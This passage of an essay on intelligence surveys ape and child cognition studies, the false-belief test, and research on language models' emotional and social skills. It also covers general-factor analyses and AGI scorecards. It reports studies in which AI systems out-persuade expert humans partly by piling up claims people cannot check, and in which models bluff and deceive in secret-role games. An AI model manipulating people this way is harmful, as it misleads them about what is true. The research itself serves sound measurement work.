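| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

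The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored about twice as high as either ape species on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues think this strongly supports the cultural intelligence hypothesis and does not support the general intelligence hypothesis.

The exact tie on physical tasks depends on a task that each participant attempted only once, though. The children beat the chimpanzees on three of the four causality tasks, but 74% of the chimpanzees managed to use the stick, compared with 23% of the children. Without the stick task, the children would lead on physical tasks by about 73% to 67%. That comparison is hardly fair to the chimpanzees, because it leaves out the task they won most easily. The social gap also depends heavily on a few trials, falling from 38 percentage points to about 20 without the three trials of social learning.

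Guessing also makes some differences look smaller than they are. If there are two hiding places, a child who knows the answer 40% of the time and otherwise guesses will score 70%, while an ape who knows it 20% of the time and otherwise guesses will score 60%. Participants could succeed by luck on nine of the ten physical tasks but only two of the six social ones. So the children's lead was probably larger on social tasks than on physical ones, but by less than the averages suggest.

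Herrmann and colleagues raise another possible explanation of the scores. The causality tasks on which the children did better than the apes required them to judge something before acting, such as what was making a noise. Beliefs and intentions are also hidden causes. Perhaps humans have a distinctive and fairly general ability to understand hidden causes of every kind, including those in other minds. Herrmann and colleagues suggest, however, that this ability may have evolved for understanding people and spread to objects later, which is plausible, though testing toddlers cannot show it.

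### Problems with the comparison

The apes may have been at a disadvantage because the experimenter was human. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no significant difference when a member of the participant's own species replaced the human. Shyness didn't hold the apes back either, since they approached new people and objects more readily than the children did.

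Experience with humans seems to affect the scores, however. Kaufman, Reynolds and Kaufman (2019), in *The Structure of Ape (Hominoidea) Intelligence*, mention a 2011 study in which apes from language research centres, where they lived closely with people, did better on the social tasks than apes raised by their mothers or in nurseries. Dogs also do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones. This is good evidence that the two kinds of skill can vary separately. It also suggests that the social tasks partly measure how well an animal is adapted to humans, which is narrower than skill in dealing with other minds.

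The children had been using language for about a year, and adults had been showing them things since they were born. A general learner would learn first about whatever it encountered most often, and toddlers spend most of their time with people, so their social skill might come from practice rather than a special mechanism. The apes were older and also lived in rich social groups, but they had much less practice at being taught by humans.

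Another problem is that GreaterWrong's argument is about a general capacity to learn, whereas the battery mostly measured what participants could already do. In 2014, Victoria Wobber, Esther Herrmann and colleagues came closer to measuring learning by testing children, chimpanzees and bonobos at several ages. The children did better than the apes on social tasks at both two and four. On physical tasks, the children and apes did about equally well at two, but by four the children had moved ahead while the apes had hardly improved. Better general learning could explain the children's faster progress, but so could two more years of learning from adults.

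The battery may also be bad at detecting general ability. According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, researchers have since given all or part of it to ten other primate species, and some have tried it on parrots. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (2012), baboons and macaques did about as well as the great apes on most of it. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports a similar result for ravens, which have far smaller brains. A test that barely separates a chimpanzee from a macaque could easily miss a general difference between a chimpanzee and a child. The battery does detect some differences, since the chimpanzees beat the orangutans on physical tasks, but the tie between chimpanzees and children is weaker evidence against a general capacity than it first appears.

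### Do apes have a general factor?

Group averages don't show whether the chimpanzees who were good with objects were also good with people. In *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children and Chimpanzees* (2010), Herrmann and colleagues looked for patterns in individuals' scores on 15 of the tasks. Both species had a factor for spatial skill. The children also had separate physical and social factors, but the chimpanzees had only one other factor. This fits the idea that humans evolved a separate social ability.

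Kaufman and colleagues found a weakness in this result for the chimpanzees. Five of the seven loadings in the best model were about .17 or lower. A factor with a loading of .17 explains about 3% of the variation in a task, so there was hardly any structure to interpret.

Kaufman and colleagues found a clearer structure among 86 other chimpanzees, who took 13 tasks twice, about two and a half years apart. A model with only a general factor fitted badly, scoring .60 on an index where researchers usually want about .95. Models that added narrower abilities scored between .92 and 1.00. One of these abilities covered three communication tasks, and they compare it to the knowledge people pick up from their culture. So these chimpanzees seem to have had something like g, with a partly separate social ability beneath it, as in the CHC model of human abilities.

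The model did not fully fit the results when the same chimpanzees took the test again, or when Kaufman and colleagues applied it to Herrmann's 106 chimpanzees. Scores on single tasks were also very unstable, with a typical correlation of .24 between the first and second attempts. The general factor was more stable, with a correlation of .75.

Genetic evidence is also consistent with some general ability. *Chimpanzee intelligence is heritable* (2014) reports that relatives resembled each other in some abilities but not others, and that the same genes may affect several abilities. The Christian Science Monitor's *Some chimps smarter than others, say scientists* (2014) puts the sample at 99 chimpanzees and reports that genes accounted for up to half of the differences in performance.

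More recent work suggests that ape social skill might not be a single ability. In *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026) gave six tasks to 48 apes of four species over a year and a half, and combined the results with those from other tasks the same apes had done. Scores on the non-social tasks correlated substantially with each other. Scores on the social tasks did not correlate with each other or with the non-social scores. In *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, macaques' scores on three social tasks also correlated weakly, at .03 to .16. Theory of mind tests for people often correlate just as weakly.

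As with those tests, poor measurement could be the reason. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*, Manuel Bohn points out that the sample was small and that nobody has built tools specifically to assess the different parts of ape cognition. The Brighter Side of News' *Great apes show mental differences that do not follow human rules* adds that the researchers considered one reasoning task too unreliable for comparing individuals.

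Positive correlations between tasks can also be misleading. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, notes that an apparent general factor can arise when several tasks depend on one narrow mechanism, such as learning by association. If five puzzles reward the same trick, animals that are better at that trick will tend to do well on all five, even if they are no better at other kinds of problem.

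Even an excellent measure of g in chimpanzees would describe only how they differ from one another. GreaterWrong's entry compares this with ranking pigeons by how well they fly, from which an inventor could not learn how birds stay in the air. Apes could have a strong general factor even if social learning caused the gap between them and us, and they could lack one even if a general capacity caused the gap.

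### The false-belief study of 1985

If understanding people has a mechanism of its own, some people should have trouble with it while reasoning normally about other things. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith reported evidence of this in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985).

They acted out a scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble has moved. Two control questions check that the child knows where the marble is now and remembers where it was at first.

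| Group | Children | Average verbal mental age | Passed the belief question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 20 | About 5½ | 4 (20%) |
| Down's syndrome | 14 | About 3 | 12 (86%) |
| Typically developing | 27 | Not tested (average age about 4½) | 23 (85%) |

Every child answered the control questions correctly, so the autistic children had followed the story. Low general ability doesn't explain their answers either, because the children with Down's syndrome had lower mental ages and most of them still passed.

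Leslie and Laila Thaiss strengthened this conclusion in 1992 by using a photograph in place of Sally's belief. Someone photographs an object and then moves it, and the child has to say where it is in the picture. Autistic children mostly got this right but still struggled with the question about belief. One criticism is that the two questions may not be equally hard, because the photograph is merely out of date, whereas Sally is wrong about the present.

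Other research makes it less certain that theory of mind depends on a specific mechanism. Francesca Happé found in 1995 that passing theory-of-mind tests depended heavily on language. Typically developing children had a 50% chance of passing at a verbal mental age of about four, and autistic children at about nine. In the same year, Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal reported that most of the deaf children they tested also failed, and suggested that these children had missed early conversations about what people think. If so, theory of mind helps children learn from others and also partly depends on that learning.

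Paul Bloom and Tim German argued in 2000 that a child needs more than theory of mind to pass the test, since the child also has to follow the story and resist pointing to the marble. They also argued that theory of mind includes many abilities the test doesn't measure. The sociologist Damian Milton later pointed out that the misunderstanding is mutual, because people who aren't autistic often misread autistic people.

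The 1985 study is still reasonable evidence that someone can find a question about a belief hard but be able to answer a similar question about an object. It is poor evidence that autistic people lack a theory of mind, because four of the twenty children passed and many others would probably have passed when they were older.

### How a narrow skill can have broad effects

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their power to accumulated culture more than to individual cleverness. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared carefully. The explorers made cakes from it without following the whole procedure, and they grew weaker although they had plenty to eat. Both men died,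 but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

The explorers had human brains and strong reasons to use them, but they couldn't work out in a few weeks what local children learned from their parents. The procedure could have developed without anyone ever understanding all of it. If each generation copies what works and occasionally improves it, a group can develop methods that no member could have invented alone. Henrich calls such a group a collective brain, and expects larger and better connected groups to accumulate more knowledge.

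The example shows that general intelligence can fail without culture, but culture may still depend on general intelligence. Somebody had to notice that a new way of preparing nardoo made people less ill. Learners also have to recognise which parts of a demonstration matter and adapt them to a plant or tool that looks slightly different. The apes' low scores for social learning could reflect a lack of this understanding as well as a lack of interest in copying.

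Pinker (2010) proposes in *The Cognitive Niche* that intelligence, sociality and language evolved together, rather than one coming first. Someone who knows how to make a trap can use that knowledge herself, and with language she can also trade it for something else. This makes cooperation more worthwhile, which makes knowledge more valuable. Pinker's account fits the evidence at least as well as either of the simpler ones, partly because it is harder to refute. It allows for toddlers who are especially good with people and for adults with a broad ability to reason.

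A skill can therefore work in only one domain and still help its owner achieve goals in many others. Reading works only on writing, and someone can struggle to read while reasoning well, but a person who learns to read can go on to learn chemistry, law or roof repair. Learning from other people is similar. The engineer from the first section learned the strength of steel from teachers and books, which she could do partly because she understood as a small child what adults were trying to show her.

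So even if understanding people has its own mechanism, that is no reason to leave it out of a measure of success at goals. The same argument gives less support to the view that social skill is a sign of general capacity in any mind. Children need people to teach them language before they can use books, but an AI system can learn a great deal of human culture from text without following anyone's gaze.

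## Language models on tests of emotional and social skill

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text. Their training data contains more writing about grief, flirting and office politics than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they have never had to make friends themselves. To find out how much social skill they had learned from text, researchers began with the tests they already used on people.

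### Scores on emotional intelligence tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five tests of ability emotional intelligence to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. In December 2024 and January 2025, each model took each test ten times in separate conversations.

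Two of the tests describe a situation and ask what somebody feels. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker should presumably pick relief over regret or sadness. The other three tests ask how to handle a feeling. In one item, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting, and you choose among five responses.

| Test | Models' average | People's average |
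|---|---|---|
| Managing emotions | 78% | 52% |
| Understanding emotions | 78% | 60% |
| Recognising blends of emotions | 85% | 67% |
| Regulating your own emotions at work | 86% | 56% |
| Managing other people's emotions at work | 75% | 45% |
| **All five** | **81%** | **56%** |

The human averages come from the studies that originally validated the tests, whose participants were mostly students and paid online volunteers. So the models beat ordinary people, but not necessarily the most perceptive ones. On the test of blended emotions, the models' average was one standard deviation above the human average, so about one person in six would do at least as well. The human averages also vary between samples. Schlegel and colleagues later gave the last test in the table to 97 other people, who averaged 54%. Using that average would cut the models' lead from 30 points to 21.

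Models also do well when they have to write their own answers. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, an earlier pilot study, used a scale on which test-takers describe how fictional characters would feel. ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard both scored 97, compared with averages of 56 for French men and 59 for French women.

In Schlegel and colleagues' study, ChatGPT-o1, which works through problems step by step before answering, tied with DeepSeek V3 for the highest overall score, at 84%. But it scored 74% on managing other people's emotions at work, below the older ChatGPT-4's 82%.

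### The tests that ChatGPT-4 wrote

Schlegel and colleagues then told ChatGPT-4 the correct answers to the items it had missed and asked it to write a new version of each test, including the answers. Across five studies, 467 people took an original test and ChatGPT-4's version of it.

On average, people scored 62% on the original tests and 63% on ChatGPT-4's versions, and a statistical test confirmed that the difficulty was equivalent. Large differences on individual tests cancelled out in this average. People scored 69% on a short form of the original test of managing emotions and 93% on ChatGPT-4's version, which was far too easy. On blended emotions, they scored 68% on the original and 47% on the new version.

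That 47% is hard to interpret because ChatGPT-4 may have written subtle questions that most people got wrong, or marked the wrong answers as correct. A few items had so few "correct" responses that the second explanation seems quite likely for some of them.

Scores on the original and new versions correlated at .46 on average, which is respectable given that most of the original tests were unreliable in these samples. The new tests correlated somewhat less with a vocabulary test and with other emotional intelligence tests, though the samples were too small to be sure of the difference. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT-4 can produce a useful first draft of a test but can't replace the trials that weed out bad items.

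Inventing a situation in which someone would feel both pride and sadness seems to take more than picking the right word from a list. But a model could have copied the original scenarios, so Schlegel and colleagues asked 434 other people to compare the new scenarios with the originals. Only 12% of the new scenarios closely resembled any original, and even these usually differed in their details or in the emotion involved.

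### What a high score leaves open

The models may have seen the test questions in training, since the full item lists for three of the five tests are available online. A model that had memorised the answers would score well without understanding anything. Memorisation probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because the models' lead was 30 points on the copyrighted test of regulating your own emotions, compared with 18 to 26 on the three public tests. This is only weak evidence, because copyright doesn't reliably keep text out of training data.

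Even if the training data doesn't include the exact test items, it contains a lot of similar material. Experts or psychological theories determine the correct answers on these tests, and textbooks explain those theories. A model that has learned the theory of conflict management can apply it to a question about a crying colleague. Chollet would count this preparation as prior knowledge and give less credit for the result, though it isn't cheating, since a psychology student would do the same.

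Another worry is that chatbots pick the nicest answer, since their developers train them to sound helpful. This wouldn't work on the test of managing other people's emotions, where each of five strategies, including avoiding the conflict and competing to win it, is correct in exactly four of the twenty items. A model that always gave way would score 20%. Picking the nicest answer could work rather well on the test of regulating your own emotions, where the models got their highest average. Each item offers two constructive thoughts and two destructive ones, such as blaming your boss, and choosing both constructive thoughts earns full marks.

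Tests of theory of mind have similar problems. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), several models surpassed children aged seven to ten on simple false-belief stories like the one about Sally's marble, though they did worse on questions about what one character thinks another believes. GPT-4 did about as well as adults. Such structured tasks may make the models' social reasoning look more robust than it is, according to the survey. *Theory Trace Card* (2026) argues that people treat high scores as evidence of general social reasoning, although false-belief stories don't test whether a model can understand feelings, notice the social context, or use its inferences to decide how to act.

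If intelligence is defined by achieving goals, the biggest limitation of a multiple-choice test is that nobody responds to the answer, so the test doesn't measure whether the model could achieve anything with it. A model can correctly choose "offer the frightened owner a private meeting" without having to word the offer, notice that he finds it insulting, and try something else. In Legg and Hutter's terms, each question is an environment that ends after one action and rewards the model for matching the answer key.

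A high test score might still predict success in practice. Tiredness, bad moods and reluctance weaken the link in people, who often know how to calm someone down but shout at them anyway. Schlegel and colleagues point out that a model doesn't have these problems and could apply what it knows in every conversation. If so, a test score might predict a model's behaviour better than a person's. But real conversations are more ambiguous than test items, and small changes to a prompt can disrupt a model's answers, so researchers have to measure the outcomes directly.

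### Changing the minds of real people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did this for persuasion. Their preprint, released in June and later extended, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, supported the work and employs several of the researchers.

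In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, usually for about 15 minutes, with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

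The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to some of the best debaters in the world. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, helped choose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000 on top of a bonus for each conversation. The canvassers worked for a professional fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

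| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, beat every group. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

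For the coaching, debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. It also showed them how far each of their conversations had persuaded the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation. The last figure in the table compares the coached debaters with AI in the same experiment. By that method, the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points. Coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement in the debaters' own results was too small to distinguish from chance.

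Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies did close the gap. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were almost completely unable to tell when their partner's claims were false.

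One can reasonably doubt that persuasion shows social intelligence, because the AI may have won by knowing more facts and typing faster. A large 2025 study by Hackenburg and others, described in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), supports this doubt. It found that factual richness mattered much more than tailoring messages to the individual. If an AI can persuade someone without adapting to them, its success is poor evidence that it understands them. But Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, so the question isn't settled.

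Slowing the AI down removed its advantage in speed but not in knowledge. It still made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with four or five for the coached debaters, so knowing more facts may explain how it kept up. Yudkowsky compares minds that have the same resources. His method would rate the two as equal if only words and time count as resources, but the AI's extra knowledge could count as one too. A definition based on results would rate the full-speed AI above the debaters. Under that definition, the AI's method would matter only if it stopped working when circumstances changed, for example if people learned to distrust arguments that contain many facts.

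The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but it didn't collect three times as much money, because people in the control group also gave.

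The donors also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. None of these measurements depends on whether Opus 4.6 felt anything. This supports Legg and Hutter's reply on emotion, because the donors responded at least as well to the AI's text as to the canvassers, whatever feelings contribute to the canvassers' skill.

The effects on opinion mostly wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first. This may not matter if an AI's goal requires only a single signature, but an AI that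 needs someone's lasting support would have to keep talking to them.

The experiments also left out much of what makes people persuasive. The conversations were all in text, the participants were volunteers who didn't know each other, and the stakes were low. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better than those tested, and that the AI's advantage might not extend to persuaders whom the audience already trusts. The union's negotiator has known the factory owner for ten years and can see his face across the table, so the results don't show that an AI could replace her.

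### Games in which models pursue social goals

Persuasion is only one social goal, and experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive. Zhou and colleagues introduced SOTOPIA, a test environment in which language models interact with one another instead. Each model plays a character with a social goal, and the two characters talk, according to *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025). The main scores measure how far each character achieved its goal, how their relationship changed, and whether they learned anything important. A negotiator who bullied the owner into signing would score well on the goal and badly on the relationship.

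*Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) reports 450 SOTOPIA tasks, covering cooperation, competition and mixtures of the two. Most tasks are single conversations. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) linked many conversations in a series and found that models with a simple memory got worse at achieving their goals as the series went on, while humans kept doing well. This matters for jobs like the negotiator's, where each round of talks depends on what both sides remember from earlier rounds.

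Another language model usually does the scoring in SOTOPIA, which is a weakness because such judges tend to favour longer answers and answers like their own. *SI-Bench* (2025) also criticises this kind of test for relying on templated scenarios and on simulated partners, who may not talk or scheme the way people do.

*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) replaces the judge with 22 games whose rules determine the winner. Some are simple contests such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Others involve bargaining, bluffing or forming alliances, and in six of these some players have secret roles. Ten models played 4,588 games against one another. The strongest were GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o. Most of the models were small or old, so their mistakes don't show what the best models of late 2026 would do.

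GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o did best overall. But Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model and the worst overall, came first in three games, including Sheriff of Nottingham, in which merchants try to talk or bribe their way past an inspector. The stronger models often took the bribes, which increased their own gold but left the smuggler with even more. Qwen3-1.7B inspected most of the bags anyway. Since the game ranks players by gold, taking a bribe was usually a mistake, though it would have been sensible if the goal were simply to maximise one's own gold.

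The models' performance also depended on which side they played. In Resistance, loyal players try to keep hidden spies off the teams sent on missions. GPT-5-mini was the best of the ten models at keeping spies off the teams but only average when playing as a spy. Detecting deception and deceiving others seem to be partly different skills, and a single score for social skill would hide the difference.

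In the game Chameleon, every player except one outsider knows a secret word, and the players who know it must show each other that they do without letting the outsider guess it. In one game, GPT-5-mini's players hinted at "rugby" with clues such as "scrum" and "lineout". Then, as they argued about who the outsider was, one of them said that all the clues pointed to rugby. GPT-5-mini gave away the word like this in 70% of its games and GPT-4o in 96%. This looks like a basic failure to track who is listening, although the instructions didn't warn players that the outsider could read the discussion.

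He and colleagues also checked whether social skill transferred from one game to another. GPT-5-mini played ten practice games of Werewolves, in which hidden werewolves try to avoid being voted out, and wrote itself a strategy guide. With the guide, its werewolves won 67% of their games, up from 37% without it. Guides it wrote after playing other games brought no clear improvement on average. The advice therefore seems to have been specific to the game, but the experiment changed only the model's instructions, and further training might produce a more general skill.

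### Calculating a general factor across models

Researchers can calculate a general factor for language models the same way psychologists calculate g for people. They put the test scores in a table with a row for each model instead of each person and a column for each test, and the factor summarises the correlations between the columns. Like g, it can only be calculated for a group, not for a single model.

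In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) applied this to scores developers had posted on the website Hugging Face. Many models there are slight variations on others, so Ilić and Gignac cut the initial 3,862 to 591. The twelve tests covered mathematics, reading, common sense and specialised knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging .73, compared with .45 to .50 for people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the differences in scores, while in people it usually accounts for 40% to 50%.

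Part of the gap comes from measurement. Models don't get tired, so they can answer thousands of questions, which makes their scores much more reliable than people's. The twelve tests were also less varied than a full IQ test, and none of them measured spatial ability.

Later studies mostly found the same pattern. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports a single general factor in other Hugging Face data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a general factor that accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests, and suggests that many popular tests measure the same thing.

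Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the general factor has been weakening. It accounted for 92% of the variation on four tests among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that models built for reasoning have begun to specialise. This is very uncertain, because the first group had eight models and the second four. Even unrelated scores would usually produce a large first factor in a sample of four.

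A strong general factor doesn't show that models have a general mechanism. Krakauer points out that newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, which is enough to make scores correlate. Take four imaginary models:

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Reading emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 2023 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 2026 | 80 | 90 |
| D | 2026 | 90 | 80 |

Within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at reading emotions. Yet across all four models, the two skills have a correlation of .92, because developers improved both between 2023 and 2026. They could have done this by training each skill separately.

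Differences in model size can also produce a general factor. Suppose that every test correlates at .8 with the computing power used in training, and that nothing else connects the tests. By Spearman's rule, any two tests will correlate at .8 × .8 = .64, and a general factor will account for 64% of the variation, almost the same as Ilić and Gignac found. That factor would measure the computing power used in training. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a different set of scores and concluded that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size.

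Size, measured by a model's number of parameters, probably explains only part of the general factor Ilić and Gignac found. It correlated with that factor at only .54, so it accounted for about 29% of the differences between models on that factor. Shared training data could explain some of the rest. Most models learn from much the same web pages, and a developer who collects more of them, or cleans them up better, will improve a model's history, law and medicine together. This resembles Thomson's explanation of g by overlapping samples. Bigger models and better data may also work by giving a model a more general ability to reason, and the correlations fit either explanation.

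Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence. It might instead reflect achievement, meaning that a model has learned a lot about many subjects but can't necessarily solve new kinds of problems.

### Whether social scores rise with the others

None of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests measured emotional or social skill, so we can't tell from their general factor whether such skill belongs with the abilities they did test. The best direct evidence comes from the games in *SocialGym*. Across the ten models, overall success in the games correlated at .79 with a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and at .83 and .89 with two tests of theory of mind. With so few models, the true correlation behind the .79 could easily be anywhere from about .3 to .95. The models also varied greatly in size, and differences in size may explain this correlation as well as the general factor.

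Some social skills fitted the pattern much less well. Success in the economic games barely correlated with general knowledge, although the ranking included only two such games and their results weren't very reliable. Keeping secrets correlated at .85 to .91 with one of the theory of mind tests but only at .34 to .51 with tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The 2025 persuasion study described in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* also found that increasing a model's size was not one of the main ways to make it more persuasive. If that holds up, persuasion should load less heavily on a general factor than mathematics does.

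Language models' social scores probably rise with their other scores to some extent, but not enough to infer one from the other. In the spring of 2026, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 was better than professional canvassers at raising money for charity, but it scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that people can work out without instructions. This supports the critics who say that skill with people isn't the same as general intelligence, at least in a machine. It also supports those who want any measure of intelligence to include social goals, because a forecaster who saw only the ARC-AGI-3 score could not have predicted that Opus 4.6 would be able to persuade strangers to donate.

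## Scorecards for artificial general intelligence and the weight they give social ability

A single test can give a badly misleading idea of what a model can do, so a scorecard combines the results of many. Its designers have to decide whether to include social ability and how much weight to give it, and recent designers have chosen very differently.

### The ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*

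In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They argue that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so they start from the CHC model of human abilities. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop that model, is a co-author.

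According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), McGrew listed 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues later dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. None of the 16 is emotional or social, although MacCann and colleagues argue that emotional intelligence is also a broad ability in humans.

The resulting scorecard has ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total.

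| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what it has recently learned | 0% | 0% |
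| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently without inventing them | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

A system that scores 100% counts as AGI. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a perfect score was unlikely within a year, mainly because models couldn't retain what they learned from one conversation to the next. The scores don't describe newer systems. They also involve some judgement, because the definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so different graders may reach different totals.

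### Where theory of mind comes in

Theory of mind, or understanding what other people think, is one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning. It is worth 2% of the total score, the same as deduction and calculus. Induction is worth 4%, and planning and adaptation are worth 1% each. Having a natural, responsive voice, which is scored under auditory processing, counts for more than theory of mind, at 3%.

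In the sample question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The chips inside are mouldy, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know that. To earn the 2% for theory of mind, it must at least match human accuracy on two published tests, FANToM (87.5%) and ToMBench (85.4%). GPT-4 got nothing and GPT-5 got the full 2%.

GPT-5 already has full marks for theory of mind, so a later model that understood people far better would get the same score.

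Hendrycks and colleagues say that interpersonal skills also appear elsewhere on the scorecard. Common sense includes some empathy, as in a question about whether people would get mad at someone who burned children for fun. Captioning images well requires recognising facial emotions. Counting all of common sense (2%) and all of visual perception (4%) as social would bring the total to 8%, but that is far too high, because those parts also cover non-social topics such as dropped bottles and physically impossible videos.

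None of these tasks requires a system to change what another person does. The closest is a fluency test that asks for ways to get a reluctant child to go to school, but it gives credit for producing ideas quickly and doesn't check whether they work. In terms of the ability model of emotional intelligence, the scorecard tests some of a system's ability to perceive and understand emotions, but hardly any of its ability to manage them.

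Hendrycks and colleagues test component abilities instead of relying on broad tasks. They worry about "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness elsewhere. For example, a model with no long-term memory can reread an enormous transcript each time. An AI that persuades people by piling up facts might similarly be making up for not understanding those people. Testing components helps explain why a system fails, but it can miss a success that the component scores didn't predict.

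### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) gives social ability much more prominence. The team worked at Google DeepMind and included Shane Legg, who had defined universal intelligence with Hutter almost twenty years earlier.

Their framework has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites of several basic faculties.

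Social cognition includes theory of mind, reading cues such as tone of voice, and the social skills of cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. Burnell and colleagues note that deception and persuasion could be harmful, depending on the context.

Calling social cognition a composite comes close to Locke's view that it is ordinary intelligence applied to people. Burnell and colleagues still measure it separately, because a system might have all the necessary parts and be unable to combine them. That seems a good reason, since testing the negotiator's memory, reasoning and perception separately wouldn't show whether she could use them together while an angry owner was shouting at her.

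They propose testing systems on private tasks and giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. For each faculty, evaluators would report the percentage of people the system beats, producing a profile of ten percentages instead of one total. Falling below the human median on any faculty counts as a significant weakness, so a system that beat 99% of people on nine faculties but only 20% on social cognition would not match typical human abilities.

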